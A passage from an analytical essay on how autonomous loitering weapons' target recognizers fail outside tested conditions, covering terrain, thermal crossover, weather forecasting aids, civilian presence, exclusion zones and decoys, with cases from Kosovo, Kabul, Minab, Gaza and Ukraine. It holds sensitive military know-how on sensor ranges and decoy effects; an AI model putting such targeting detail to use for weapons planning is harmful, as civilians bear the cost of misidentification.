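A maker could address much of this by collecting more data. The 96.4% covers all five settings, so networks do well in the city and the woodland once they have trained there. If the maker adds images of farms, suburbs, snow and scrub, fewer areas will fall outside the tested range, and a commander can worry less about where the boundary runs.

Varied training is the best available remedy, but it changes only the recognizer. The boundary still doesn't keep the weapon over tested ground, and the commander still has to find out what the area contains. Training in one city also doesn't guarantee good results in another. The background alone was enough to identify 63.3% of the vehicles, so part of the accuracy a network gains from varied training may depend on the particular streets and fields in the images. To find out, the maker has to test in a city that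 was not in the training data.

Makers can also try to adapt a network without labelling a full set of new images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, describes some methods that make a network represent old and new conditions in the same way, and others that try to prepare it for changed conditions in advance. Many methods of the first kind need at least some images from the new conditions, which may be scarce for ground behind enemy lines. For infrared cameras, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, found that the choice of training data affected performance more than the generation or size of the network. Results were also very uneven when networks were trained on one set of images and tested on another, and training on the first set could work for the second even when the reverse failed.

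Uneven training data can also reduce accuracy. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network's training data included all 40 vehicle types at a 15° depression angle, but only 30 of them at 60°. At 60°, the network correctly identified the other ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when the training data included no vehicles at that angle. It mislabeled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30 types included at 60°. The network had apparently learned to classify any vehicle seen from 60° as one of those 30.

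Shaya varied the angle, not the terrain, but terrain could plausibly have the same effect. If a maker collects images of tanks in woodland but none of tractors there, the network might learn that a vehicle among trees is probably a tank. The false-attack rate for tractors in woodland could then be higher than if the maker had collected no woodland images. Staff who read "tested in woodland" in a report should therefore ask which vehicles were there.

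### Ground that changes

The same ground can look different over time. *Constellation Dataset* (2024) reports on images of one city intersection, filmed from a fixed camera high on a building in 2019 and 2020 and again in 2023. Networks trained on the 2023 images did significantly better on other images from 2023 than networks trained on the older images. Three years is much longer than a one-hour order, but not long compared with the age of many test reports.

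Fighting changes the ground much faster. Shells strip trees and dig craters, and a collapsed building turns a few flat walls into thousands of edges and corners. These shapes tend to reflect radar strongly, and sharp edges caused the target-like false alarms at Ayer. Burnt-out vehicles are a particular problem because a destroyed tank keeps much of the shape of a working one. A weapon that attacks the wreck wastes its warhead and may kill medics or civilians beside it.

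A map or satellite image from before the battle shows none of this. The commander's own side causes some of it, so the last weapon in a series may search very different ground from the first, even inside the same boundary on the same afternoon. A staff therefore needs new images of the ground before renewing an order. Getting them is easier than checking for traffic, because rubble stays where it was photographed.

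### What the clock fixes

A time limit restricts the sun's position during a search, because the sun moves at most 15° across the sky in an hour. If the maker tested the loitering weapon with the sun high, a search from 14:00 to 15:00 in summer will match that condition. Shadow length can matter if the weapon uses an ordinary camera. A vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow 1.4 m long when the sun is 60° above the horizon and 14 m long when it is at 10°. But a single cloud can remove the shadow, so the time limit doesn't guarantee that the light on the ground will match the tests.

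A parked vehicle and the soil around it warm and cool at different rates, so their temperatures usually cross twice a day, which engineers call thermal crossover or inversion. Around those times, a vehicle with a cold engine can fade into its background in a thermal camera's image.

*Comparison of the Inversion Periods* describes a test in which researchers recorded military vehicles with infrared cameras over several days, along with air temperature, humidity and cloud. Inversions typically come at dusk and dawn, so a commander can avoid the worst of them by choosing the time of day. This is only a rough guide, though, because inversions can also happen at other times. According to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), a vehicle's infrared image depends on engine heat, how well its materials hold heat, reflections, and the conditions of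 the previous hours. A tank that has just driven in from a shaded road can look quite different from one that has stood in the sun since morning.

Makers can add a sensor that measures the polarization of infrared light, which may pick out a vehicle at times of day when its temperature doesn't distinguish it from the background. But Felton, Gurton and colleagues (2010) found in *Comparison of the inversion periods for MidIR and LWIR* that polarization contrast in the long-wave band was weaker when the surroundings contained other sources of long-wave infrared. Low cloud is one such source, so how well the sensor works may depend on the weather.

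The best time of day for finding targets can also be the best for avoiding false detections. In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), researchers flew a thermal camera over people posing as poachers in vegetation. Three morning flights found 77%, 81% and 100% of them. Early morning was also best for avoiding false detections, because the ground and other surfaces stayed warm for several hours after being heated by the sun. The researchers made few flights and kept no detailed weather record, and some people may have hidden better than others. People are also much smaller than tanks. Still, the result fits the physics, and it suggests that an order to use a thermal weapon at 17:00 should take account of how sunny the afternoon has been.

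### Weather within the hour

Cloud, fog, dust and smoke do not change on a fixed schedule. A short time limit still helps a little, because a forecaster can usually predict the next twenty minutes better than the next ten hours. It helps more with a bank of fog moving in from the coast than with dust, which a column of vehicles or a single salvo can raise in seconds.

Recent tests suggest that bad weather mainly makes recognizers miss objects. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested several detectors on images of small drones with synthetic weather and seasons added. Every kind of bad weather lowered average performance, though rain had a moderate effect and falling leaves had almost none. Missed drones increased much more than false detections, apparently because the weather made the drones too faint to detect. The weather was artificial, and a drone against the sky is easier to recognize than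 a tank in a hedgerow, so this pattern may not hold on the ground.

If it does hold, it is only partly reassuring. Suppose haze halves the loitering weapon's detection rate but leaves its false-attack rate at 1%. The weapon is then no more likely to attack any given civilian vehicle, but the share of its attacks that are wrong rises from 18% to 31%, just as it does when the area holds half as many armoured vehicles.

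### Forecasting how far a sensor can see

Armed forces have software for predicting how weather will affect a sensor. American forecasters used the Electro-Optical Tactical Decision Aid in the Gulf War of 1991. Its successor, Target Acquisition Weapons Software, estimates the range at which a sensor can detect a target or lock on to it, given the type of target, the background, the sensor, the time and the forecast. Forecasters can run it hour by hour to see when thermal crossover is likely to shorten that range.

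The core of the calculation for a thermal camera is simple. If a vehicle differs from its background by Δ*T*₀ degrees, the air reduces the difference that reaches a camera at range *R* to

Δ*T*(*R*) = Δ*T*₀ e^(−β*R*)

where β measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters infrared. If the camera needs a difference of at least Δ*T*ₘᵢₙ, its greatest range is

*R* = ln(Δ*T*₀ / Δ*T*ₘᵢₙ) / β

Real programs also account for a distant target covering fewer pixels. In an invented example, a vehicle is 4 °C warmer than the field behind it, the camera needs a difference of 0.1 °C, and the air is slightly hazy, with β at 0.5 per km. The range is 7.4 km. Near crossover, when the vehicle is only 0.2 °C warmer, the range falls to 1.4 km. If fog raises β to 5 per km, the range is 0.7 km even for the warmer vehicle.

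The US Army's Integrated Weather Effects Decision Aid takes a simpler approach, comparing the forecast with a list of weather limits for each piece of equipment. It colours the result green, amber or red so that staff can see which systems will have trouble and when.

Both kinds of aid were designed mainly for human crews. Range predictions are traditionally based on experiments John Johnson published in 1958, in which people needed about four pairs of light and dark lines across a target to recognize it half the time. A learned recognizer may need more or less detail. More importantly, a forecast that the camera will detect vehicles at 3 km does not predict how often the software will mistake a tractor for a tank at that distance.

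A maker could close much of this gap by publishing error rates for different levels of contrast. If the trials showed a false-attack rate of 1% whenever the temperature difference at the camera was above 1 °C, a forecaster could estimate the hours and ranges at which that rate was likely to hold. The commander could then use the forecast to decide when the search should end. The calculation would still depend on the forecast of β, which can't account for unpredictable events such as smoke from a fuel depot set on fire upwind.

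### Radar

Radar supplies its own illumination. Novak and colleagues noted in 1993 that their sensor worked at any time of day or night, and that dense fog or thick cloud would not have degraded its images. A commander with a radar-guided weapon can therefore mostly ignore sunset, thermal crossover and cloud.

Weather still has some effect on radar. Heavy rain weakens the signal, much more at the 33 GHz that Lincoln Laboratory used than at the roughly 10 GHz used for the MSTAR images. Wet soil and wet snow reflect differently from dry ground, and trees in leaf hide more than bare ones. In 1995, Novak and colleagues listed season and region among the reasons results from different data collections are hard to compare.

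For a radar-guided weapon, most of the remaining risk from the surroundings comes from the ground, which a commander can study on a map days in advance. A carefully drawn boundary should therefore help this kind of weapon most. But the fall from 96.4% to 19.5% happened with radar, so the map is useful only if the maker has recorded what kinds of ground the recognizer was tested on.

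## Civilian presence inside a boundary

Unlike trees and slopes, civilians can enter a loitering weapon's area after the search begins. Each civilian vehicle is another object the recognizer can mistake for a target. In the running example, doubling the civilian traffic raised the share of wrong identifications from 18% to 31%. Civilians near a real target may also die when the recognizer makes no error, for example if the weapon attacks an armoured vehicle while a bus is passing.

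The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a weapon meant to attack utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. NATO pilots made much the same mistake on 14 April 1999, when they attacked what they took for a military convoy near Djakovica, Kosovo. The convoy consisted largely of refugees, many on tractors and trailers, and more than 70 people died.

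The danger to people near a real target depends on how crowded the place is. Suppose a warhead can hurt anyone in the open within 20 m, an area of about 1,260 m². On farmland with five people outdoors per km², an average of 0.006 bystanders would be within that area during an attack. In a market street with 10,000 per km², there would be about 13. The recognizer would score the same in both places, because testers count a correct match as a success. Test results from an empty range give no information about bystanders and very little about traffic.

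People chose the targets in Kosovo, and people made the decisions behind the attacks in Kabul, Minab and Gaza in the 2020s, so those attacks are evidence about boundaries and the information used to set them, not about recognizers.

### Fences and sentries

The surest way to keep civilians out of an area is to stop them at its edge. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines, the simplest autonomous weapons, are the main exception, and a treaty specifies what an army must do to keep people away from them.

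*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, gives an army two options when it lays anti-personnel mines by hand, one of which is to keep people out. Under this option, the army must mark the edge of the minefield, fence or otherwise protect it, and have soldiers monitor it to "ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". The markings must be durable and visible to someone about to enter. The army must also try to stop people from removing the fence, and it must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over both duties.

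The other option is to use mines that destroy themselves. At least 90% must do so within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by aircraft or artillery must always meet this standard. If an army scatters 10,000 of them, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month, and up to ten after four months. The timers limit how long the mines endanger people but don't keep people away in the meantime.

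As an exception, soldiers may set up certain mines that fire fragments in one direction, without a fence or markings, for up to 72 hours. Even with this time limit, the unit that placed the mines must stay right beside them, and soldiers must watch the area to keep civilians out.

Most states soon decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed to ban the mines. The protection depended on an army staying, repairing its fences and clearing the mines afterwards, but many of the forces that laid mines did none of this. The protocol also excuses an army from fencing and clearing if enemy action forces it to leave the area. A 1996 study by military experts for the ICRC found that even professional armies had rarely used the mines as their own doctrine required. The 1997 treaty (reprinted by the National Academies Press) still requires marking, monitoring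 and fencing, but only until the mines have been destroyed.

Some governments do not accept that judgement. The United States never joined the ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat they see from Russia.

Mines are only partly comparable to the loitering weapon. They can stay live for decades, long after the army that laid them has gone, whereas the weapon searches for an hour. A commander who holds the ground could probably keep a roadblock staffed for that long, but nobody can fence a kill box behind enemy lines. The protocol's fencing rule also covers only anti-personnel mines. For anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires "all feasible precautions" and mentions fencing as one example. A weapon that attacks vehicles therefore resembles the less strictly regulated kind.

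### Open sea and declared zones

Some places, such as deserts and the middle of the ocean, are almost empty without any effort by the commander, but they are rarely completely empty. On 23 April 1982, a British naval force sailing towards the Falkland Islands detected an aircraft that seemed to be the Argentine Boeing 707 that had been shadowing it. The force's commander, Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, had permission to shoot the 707 down. The aircraft was actually a Brazilian airliner. Shortly before the order to fire, the staff noticed that it was on a straight line from Durban to Rio de Janeiro.

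Remote areas contain fewer civilians, so fewer mistakes are likely. But the share of attacks that are mistaken may not fall, because targets may be just as scarce as civilians, as in that airspace, where there was one airliner and no enemy aircraft.

A state can also declare that it will attack whatever enters an area. A week after the near miss, Britain declared a total exclusion zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the Falklands, an area of about 430,000 km². It said it would treat any ship or aircraft there without permission as hostile, whether military or civil. Few neutral ships had any reason to go there, and their owners could read the announcement. On 9 May, British aircraft attacked an Argentine trawler, the *Narwal*, which turned out to be carrying a naval officer who had been gathering intelligence. In such a remote area, an unexplained boat was fairly likely to have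 a military purpose.

Declared zones did much less to keep ships out of the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq both announced them during their war of 1980 to 1988. Shipowners kept sending tankers because the oil was there. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that attacks damaged 546 merchant ships and killed about 430 civilian sailors. Many of these attacks were deliberate, so the figures don't measure how often attackers misidentified ships, but they show that civilians with a strong enough reason will enter a zone they know to be dangerous.

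Declaring a zone does not change anyone's legal status. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, provides that a state cannot escape its duties under the law of war by declaring a zone.

### Evacuation orders and the zones in Gaza

An evacuation order is usually harder to obey than an exclusion zone at sea, because people have to leave their homes. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military told about 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to move south within 24 hours. The United Nations replied that this was impossible without devastating consequences. Most people left over the following weeks, but UN agencies estimated in early 2024 that roughly 300,000 were still in the north. Some were too ill or too old to travel, some had no transport, and others feared they could never return or would be no safer in the south.

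An evacuation order can put the civilians who stay in greater danger, because soldiers who believe that all the civilians have left may take anyone they see for an enemy. In a hypothetical district of 50,000 civilians and 500 fighters, ten civilians would remain for every fighter even if 90% of the civilians left and all the fighters stayed.

In March 2024, *Haaretz* reported, citing officers and soldiers, that Israeli commanders in Gaza drew "kill zones" around their troops, and that soldiers had orders to shoot people who entered, mainly adult men, even if they were unarmed. The people who crossed the lines could not see them. In December 2024, the paper described a similar zone along the Netzarim corridor, a strip across Gaza that Israeli troops then held. One officer recalled an announcement that the division had killed more than 200 militants, of whom the army had confirmed only ten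 as known Hamas members. Nobody had established who the other 190 or so were, so the figures don't show whether they were civilians.

The Israeli military, by contrast, told *Haaretz* that its forces in Gaza follow structured combat procedures and orders approved at the highest ranks. It has said throughout the war that it does not target civilians, that it warns residents with leaflets, calls and maps, and that Hamas fighters operate among civilians and in civilian clothes. Most of the soldiers who spoke were anonymous, and practice may have varied widely between units.

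On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, shot dead three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men were shirtless, and one carried a stick with a white cloth. The military acknowledged that the soldiers had misidentified them, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the shooting broke the rules of engagement. The soldiers had been fighting in an area where they expected ambushes but not civilians.

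Under a ceasefire in October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew behind a new boundary, the "yellow line". On 17 October, Israeli troops fired on a vehicle in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City and killed 11 members of one family, seven of them children, according to Gaza's civil defence agency. The Israeli military said that a suspicious vehicle had crossed the line and kept approaching its troops after warning shots. Civil defence officials said that many residents didn't know where the line was. Israel was just starting to mark it with yellow concrete blocks, and the BBC later found some of the blocks several hundred metres from the line on the published maps.

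These zones were meant to protect troops, and nobody has reported that a recognizer chose the targets there. But a commander could build the same assumption, that everyone has left, into a weapon's settings. If staff loosen the target profile on that basis, every car that stays or comes back becomes a possible target.

### Population estimates

Where nobody can keep civilians out, a staff has to estimate how many are there. American staffs follow *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, a Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction whose 2012 edition is public. Its method has five levels. At the lower levels, the staff checks how close civilian buildings are to the aim point and whether a different weapon or fuse would spare them. Only the fifth produces an estimate of casualties.

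For that estimate, the staff looks up how many people a type of building normally holds for its size. The tables give separate figures for day, night and special events. In simplified form,

expected casualties = affected floor area × people per unit of area × share of them likely to be hurt

Suppose a weapon would affect a house and a school, and would hurt half the people inside. The house holds two people by day and six at night, and the school holds 250 by day and nobody at night. The staff would estimate 126 casualties by day and three at night, so their choice of hour greatly affects the expected harm.

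These figures go out of date at different rates. A building's type may stay the same for decades until it changes, for example when a clinic moves in. Daytime and nighttime population figures are wrong on public holidays, or when fighting keeps everybody at home. Displacement can empty one street within days and put four families in each house on the next.

In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that the Israeli military had often used mobile phone activity across the wider neighbourhood to estimate how many civilians were in a building. This estimate can be far too low if batteries are flat or if the people who remain have crowded into a few buildings. The newspaper also found that the military sometimes struck targets several hours after last locating them. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said its methods had remained lawful.

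The American method also doesn't count people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as drivers passing on a road or pedestrians in the street, a gap acknowledged in its own instruction. For a weapon that attacks vehicles, the drivers probably matter most.

### Kabul, August 2021

Estimates of civilian presence can be wrong even when people watch a place directly, which should be more accurate than using a table. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. When he drove into the courtyard of his family's home that afternoon, a drone fired a missile at the car, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Relatives said the children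 had run out to meet the car.

The Pentagon admitted on 17 September that everyone killed in the strike was a civilian. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that the crew had misread what they saw, partly because of confirmation bias. He also found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to miss at the time. He found no violation of the law but recommended better checks for civilians before a strike.

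The crew therefore made two mistakes. They took an aid worker's car for a bomber's, which is the error of attacking a false target, and they missed the people beside it. These mistakes were separate, because the children would have been just as close if Ahmadi really had been carrying a bomb. The crew were observing almost continuously, so their picture of the courtyard was seconds old rather than hours, but the number of people near the car still changed between the decision and the impact.

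### Minab, February 2026

By contrast, an attack in the Iranian city of Minab relied on records that were years out of date. On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a descendant of the missile that the US Navy once fired at ships. In Minab, however, people had chosen a fixed target on land.

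The school's site had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separated the building from the base by 2016, although it is unclear exactly when the school opened. Reuters reporters found that the school had been easy to locate online (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard).

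An American analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note was in a system that didn't share data with the others, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarizes in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN reported in July 2026 that senior officers had received warnings before the strike that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Pearls and Irritations recounts in *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*. A later CNN report, which Egypt Independent carried, described failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

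Getting the building type wrong also makes the population estimate wrong, because the tables give very different daytime figures for a naval facility and a school. Just Security put the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264. Even staff who knew about the school could have used the wrong timetable, because the strike fell on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) called for an inquiry into whether those responsible should have known that the building would be full before midday.

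A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base. The size of the boundary was therefore not the problem. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

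How much AI contributed is disputed. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staffs plan strikes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon investigators found that some staff at US Central Command had relied on Maven too heavily, and officials said that some had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Both accounts appear in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

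Others blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor) cites sources who said the errors were human, and it adds that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that a human had probably made the final decision. Software and human error could both have contributed, since a program can put forward an outdated record that a person then approves. The Pentagon's report might settle the matter, but *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that officials would withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

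### How quickly an area fills

If the search is short, these estimates need to stay accurate only briefly. A commander might therefore argue that an area empty at 14:00 will still be nearly empty at 15:00, but that depends on how fast people can get in. The table shows how long someone just outside a square area would need to reach its centre by the shortest route.

| Width of the area | On foot, 5 km/h | Tractor, 20 km/h | Car, 60 km/h |
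|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 km | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 km | 6 minutes | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |

People who enter a large area on foot may not reach the middle during an hour-long search, but people in cars could. Newcomers spread through a smaller area sooner, so a commander who shrinks the boundary also has to shorten the search to limit their presence to the same degree.

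Suppose the road to the next town crosses the loitering weapon's 10 km area and normally carries 120 cars an hour at 60 km/h. Each car takes ten minutes to cross, so the area usually contains 20 cars. If the road is empty when the search begins and normal traffic resumes at once, the number of cars climbs steadily and is back to 20 after ten minutes. The empty start reduces the average number of cars by 75% over a five-minute search, but by only about 8% over an hour. A short time limit can therefore greatly reduce the number of cars present during the search, but only if the area was empty at the start and the search ends before ordinary traffic fills it.

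Wartime traffic may differ from ordinary traffic. In Minab, the attack on Iran itself put parents on the road. Air strikes began across the country at 9:45, and by 10:00 staff at the school were reportedly calling parents to collect their children, according to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026). Many families were still on their way when the missiles hit. The provincial governor put the strike at 10:45, as Amnesty International reports in *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*, while a teacher who survived told reporters that it was around 11:16, according to Airwars. At either time, parents were driving towards the target when there would normally have been no school traffic. A local prosecutor counted seven parents among the dead.

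People can return just as suddenly. When Israeli forces opened the roads to northern Gaza on 27 January 2025, more than 370,000 people moved north within about two days, by UN estimates. In Lebanon, a ceasefire took effect at 4:00 a.m. on 27 November 2024, and cars crowded the roads south that morning, although the Israeli military had warned residents to stay away from villages near its troops. An area that has been empty for weeks can fill in a morning, and images from those weeks would not show that people were about to return.

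Brehm (2017) argues in *Defending the Boundary* that people must limit each attack in space and time so that they can recognize changes and adjust in time. A short limit therefore has a second use, because an observer can watch a small area for ten minutes more closely than a large one for an hour. But someone has to be watching and able to communicate with the weapon. If nobody is watching, the commander will find out only when the search is over that cars had entered the area.

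## Decoys and an enemy who adapts to the boundary

An enemy who knows or guesses where weapons will search can place decoys there and move them when the boundary changes. Fog and trees do not respond to the boundary in this way.

A few decoys can greatly change the error rates. In the running example, an hour's search is expected to produce 4.5 correct attacks and one false one. If the enemy adds ten decoys to the ground the loitering weapon sweeps, and the recognizer matches them as often as it matches real vehicles, the expected number of false attacks rises to ten. The share of attacks that are false rises from 18% to 69%. If the enemy also drives half the real vehicles away, that share reaches 82%.

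### When the enemy influences the choice of area

Commanders often choose an area because somebody has seen targets there, so the enemy can have some influence on the choice. Suppose a staff has images of ten valleys, each with two real armoured vehicles in plain view, and the enemy has set out eight decoys in one of them. Decoys make up 29% of the vehicles in the images. If the staff cannot tell decoys from real vehicles and sends the weapon to the valley with the most vehicles, decoys make up 80% of what it finds.

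A tighter boundary does not help against decoys. Searching only close to a reported position lowered the wrong share in the model by Kish and colleagues, but the model assumes a real target is nearby. If the reported position is that of a group of decoys, a small search area around it contains all the decoys and excludes most of the ground where real vehicles might be.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war over Kosovo is probably the best-known contest between decoys and a modern air force, although people identified the targets. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) draws on 28 missions and 73 strikes in an A-10, a ground-attack aircraft. Serbian troops put out more decoys as the war went on, and they learned to move at night, under cloud or in civilian vehicles. NATO's tactics rarely worked for more than a few days before the Serbs adjusted.

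The number of vehicles NATO hit is still disputed. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) sets out most of the rival counts and defends the US Air Force's figures. The number of wrecks comes from a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 2000).

| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
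| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks found on the ground | 26 | 12 | not given |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claims | 13 | 6 | 27 |

The June estimate covered destroyed vehicles, while the September figures also include damaged ones. The 93 and the 26 include self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, as well as tanks. Twelve of the 26 wrecks were such guns, and the other 14 match *Newsweek*'s count of tanks.

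The disagreement is about the other 67 vehicles, for which NATO relied on sources such as satellite images and interviews with pilots. The survey team reached Kosovo in July, up to three months after the strikes, and the Air Force argued that the Serbs had towed damaged vehicles away by then. When Haun visited Kosovo in 2010, villagers described the removal of wrecks from one of the strike sites, which lends this some support. But the *Newsweek* reporters replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survey team itself suspected pilots of misidentifying a number of military vehicles and "even many civilian vehicles". *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the team's leaked draft logged only 58 accurate strikes of all kinds, against 744 that NATO had confirmed.

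According to The Independent, NATO examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. It accepted 93, removed 19 as duplicates, could not confirm 60, and attributed nine to decoys. Of the 162 strikes left after removing duplicates, decoys account for about 6% if none of the unconfirmed strikes hit a decoy, and 43% if all of them did. This range assumes that NATO was right about the 93 strikes it accepted. About 200 people had worked on the assessment for nine weeks, with access to the ground. Staff choosing the next day's targets during the war would have known much less.

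An enemy can also make a boundary out of date by leaving. On 12 May 1999, Haun was searching a village near Viti where intelligence had reported tanks. The day before, a Predator drone had spotted Serbian vehicles moving into a large building elsewhere, so he was looking for similar buildings. He found a barn near freshly dug earth banks of the kind that sheltered Serbian tanks, with heavy tracks leading to its door. He got permission to attack and bombed it.

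The family who owned the barn told Haun in 2010 that tanks had been there, but that the troops had left the day before the attack and the family had then moved in 60 sheep, a tractor and a car. The couple were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit, and they escaped into the woods. The signs Haun had relied on were all genuine, and apparently nobody had arranged them to deceive a pilot. If a boundary had been drawn around the barn on 10 May, when military vehicles were there, it would have enclosed livestock by 12 May.

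### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys. Online.UA's *Russians are increasing the number of decoy aircraft at airfields* reports that Ukrainian forces put out imitations of their equipment so that Russian gunners waste shells on them. Satellite images give a better record of Russia's decoys, many of which are aircraft painted on the ground at air bases.

*Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine* (Africk, 2024) describes the first painted decoys at Yeysk in the summer of 2023 and more at nearby bases over the following months. Imitation bombers appeared at Engels-2 and Dyagilevo after Ukrainian drones had attacked both bases. This order suggests, but doesn't prove, that Russia was responding to Ukraine's choice of targets. At Engels, the painters apparently tried to imitate the car tyres that crews had begun laying on real aircraft, according to The War Zone's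 *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron*. The British Ministry of Defence found painted fighters at Kirovskoe in Crimea and similar decoys at at least 12 other bases, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helicopters landing on painted fighter silhouettes expose flaws in Russia's decoy strategy*. There seems to be no public count of the drones these decoys have drawn.

Real equipment can serve as a decoy too. Four Tu-142 naval aircraft had been in storage at a plant in Taganrog since at least 2011. Russian forces moved three of them between 27 April and 19 May 2026, and Ukrainian drones hit two on 30 May. Militarnyi's *Tu-142 Aircraft Stored Since 2011 Moved Within a Month Before UFS Strike* gives three possible reasons for the move: to restore the aircraft, to take them somewhere safer, or to use them as decoys. If they were decoys, even a perfect recognizer would have matched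 them, because they were real Tu-142s.

### The air-base strike of June 2025

The same problem arose a year earlier in a much larger attack. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. The bases were fixed and well known, and Reuters' *Ukraine releases new footage of drone attack on Russian strategic bombers* (2025) verified the locations of four of them from the video. The SBU's head, Vasyl Malyuk, told Interfax-Ukraine that every operator had a model of the terrain and a particular aircraft to attack. The attackers knew the place about as precisely as anyone could.

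Early reports said that recognition software trained on Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum had guided the drones. Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*, attributed the claim to Clash Report, a social media account. Winberg, in *We have the technology!*, an article for a Swedish military journal, traced it to the same account and found that the account had given no source. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows the Future of Drone Warfare* repeated the claim, attributing it to "reports". CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* said the museum aircraft had "likely" provided training data, but noted that nobody had publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes.

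The videos show pilots steering the drones onto the aircraft. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack* found no direct evidence that machine vision took over at the end, but says this is possible. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes an SBU statement that drones which lost their signal had continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off automatically on contact with a designated target. Winberg points out that an ordinary autopilot can follow a stored route and land on a coordinate, which could look like AI to an observer. The strike is therefore poor evidence about how well recognizers work.

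Ukraine's Spiderweb operation is better evidence of how little one can learn from a known location. Ukraine said the drones had hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelensky said half of those were beyond repair. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), American officials put the figures at up to 20 hit and about ten destroyed. A senior NATO official's estimate, in Meduza's *Ukraine's Spiderweb operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft and destroyed 10–30* (2025), was closer to Ukraine's. Janes compared the videos with before-and-after satellite images and concluded that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more.

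Two of the possibly damaged aircraft were A-50 radar planes, of which Russia has fewer than ten in service. The video shows drones landing on their radar domes at Ivanovo. The same two aircraft had appeared in satellite images a month earlier, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Rare Russian A-50 spy planes damaged in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, Telegraph reports*. But Trench Art's *Smuggled Drones Hit Russia's Rare A-50 Radar Planes* reports that the Russian air force also keeps derelict radar planes at Ivanovo for spare parts.

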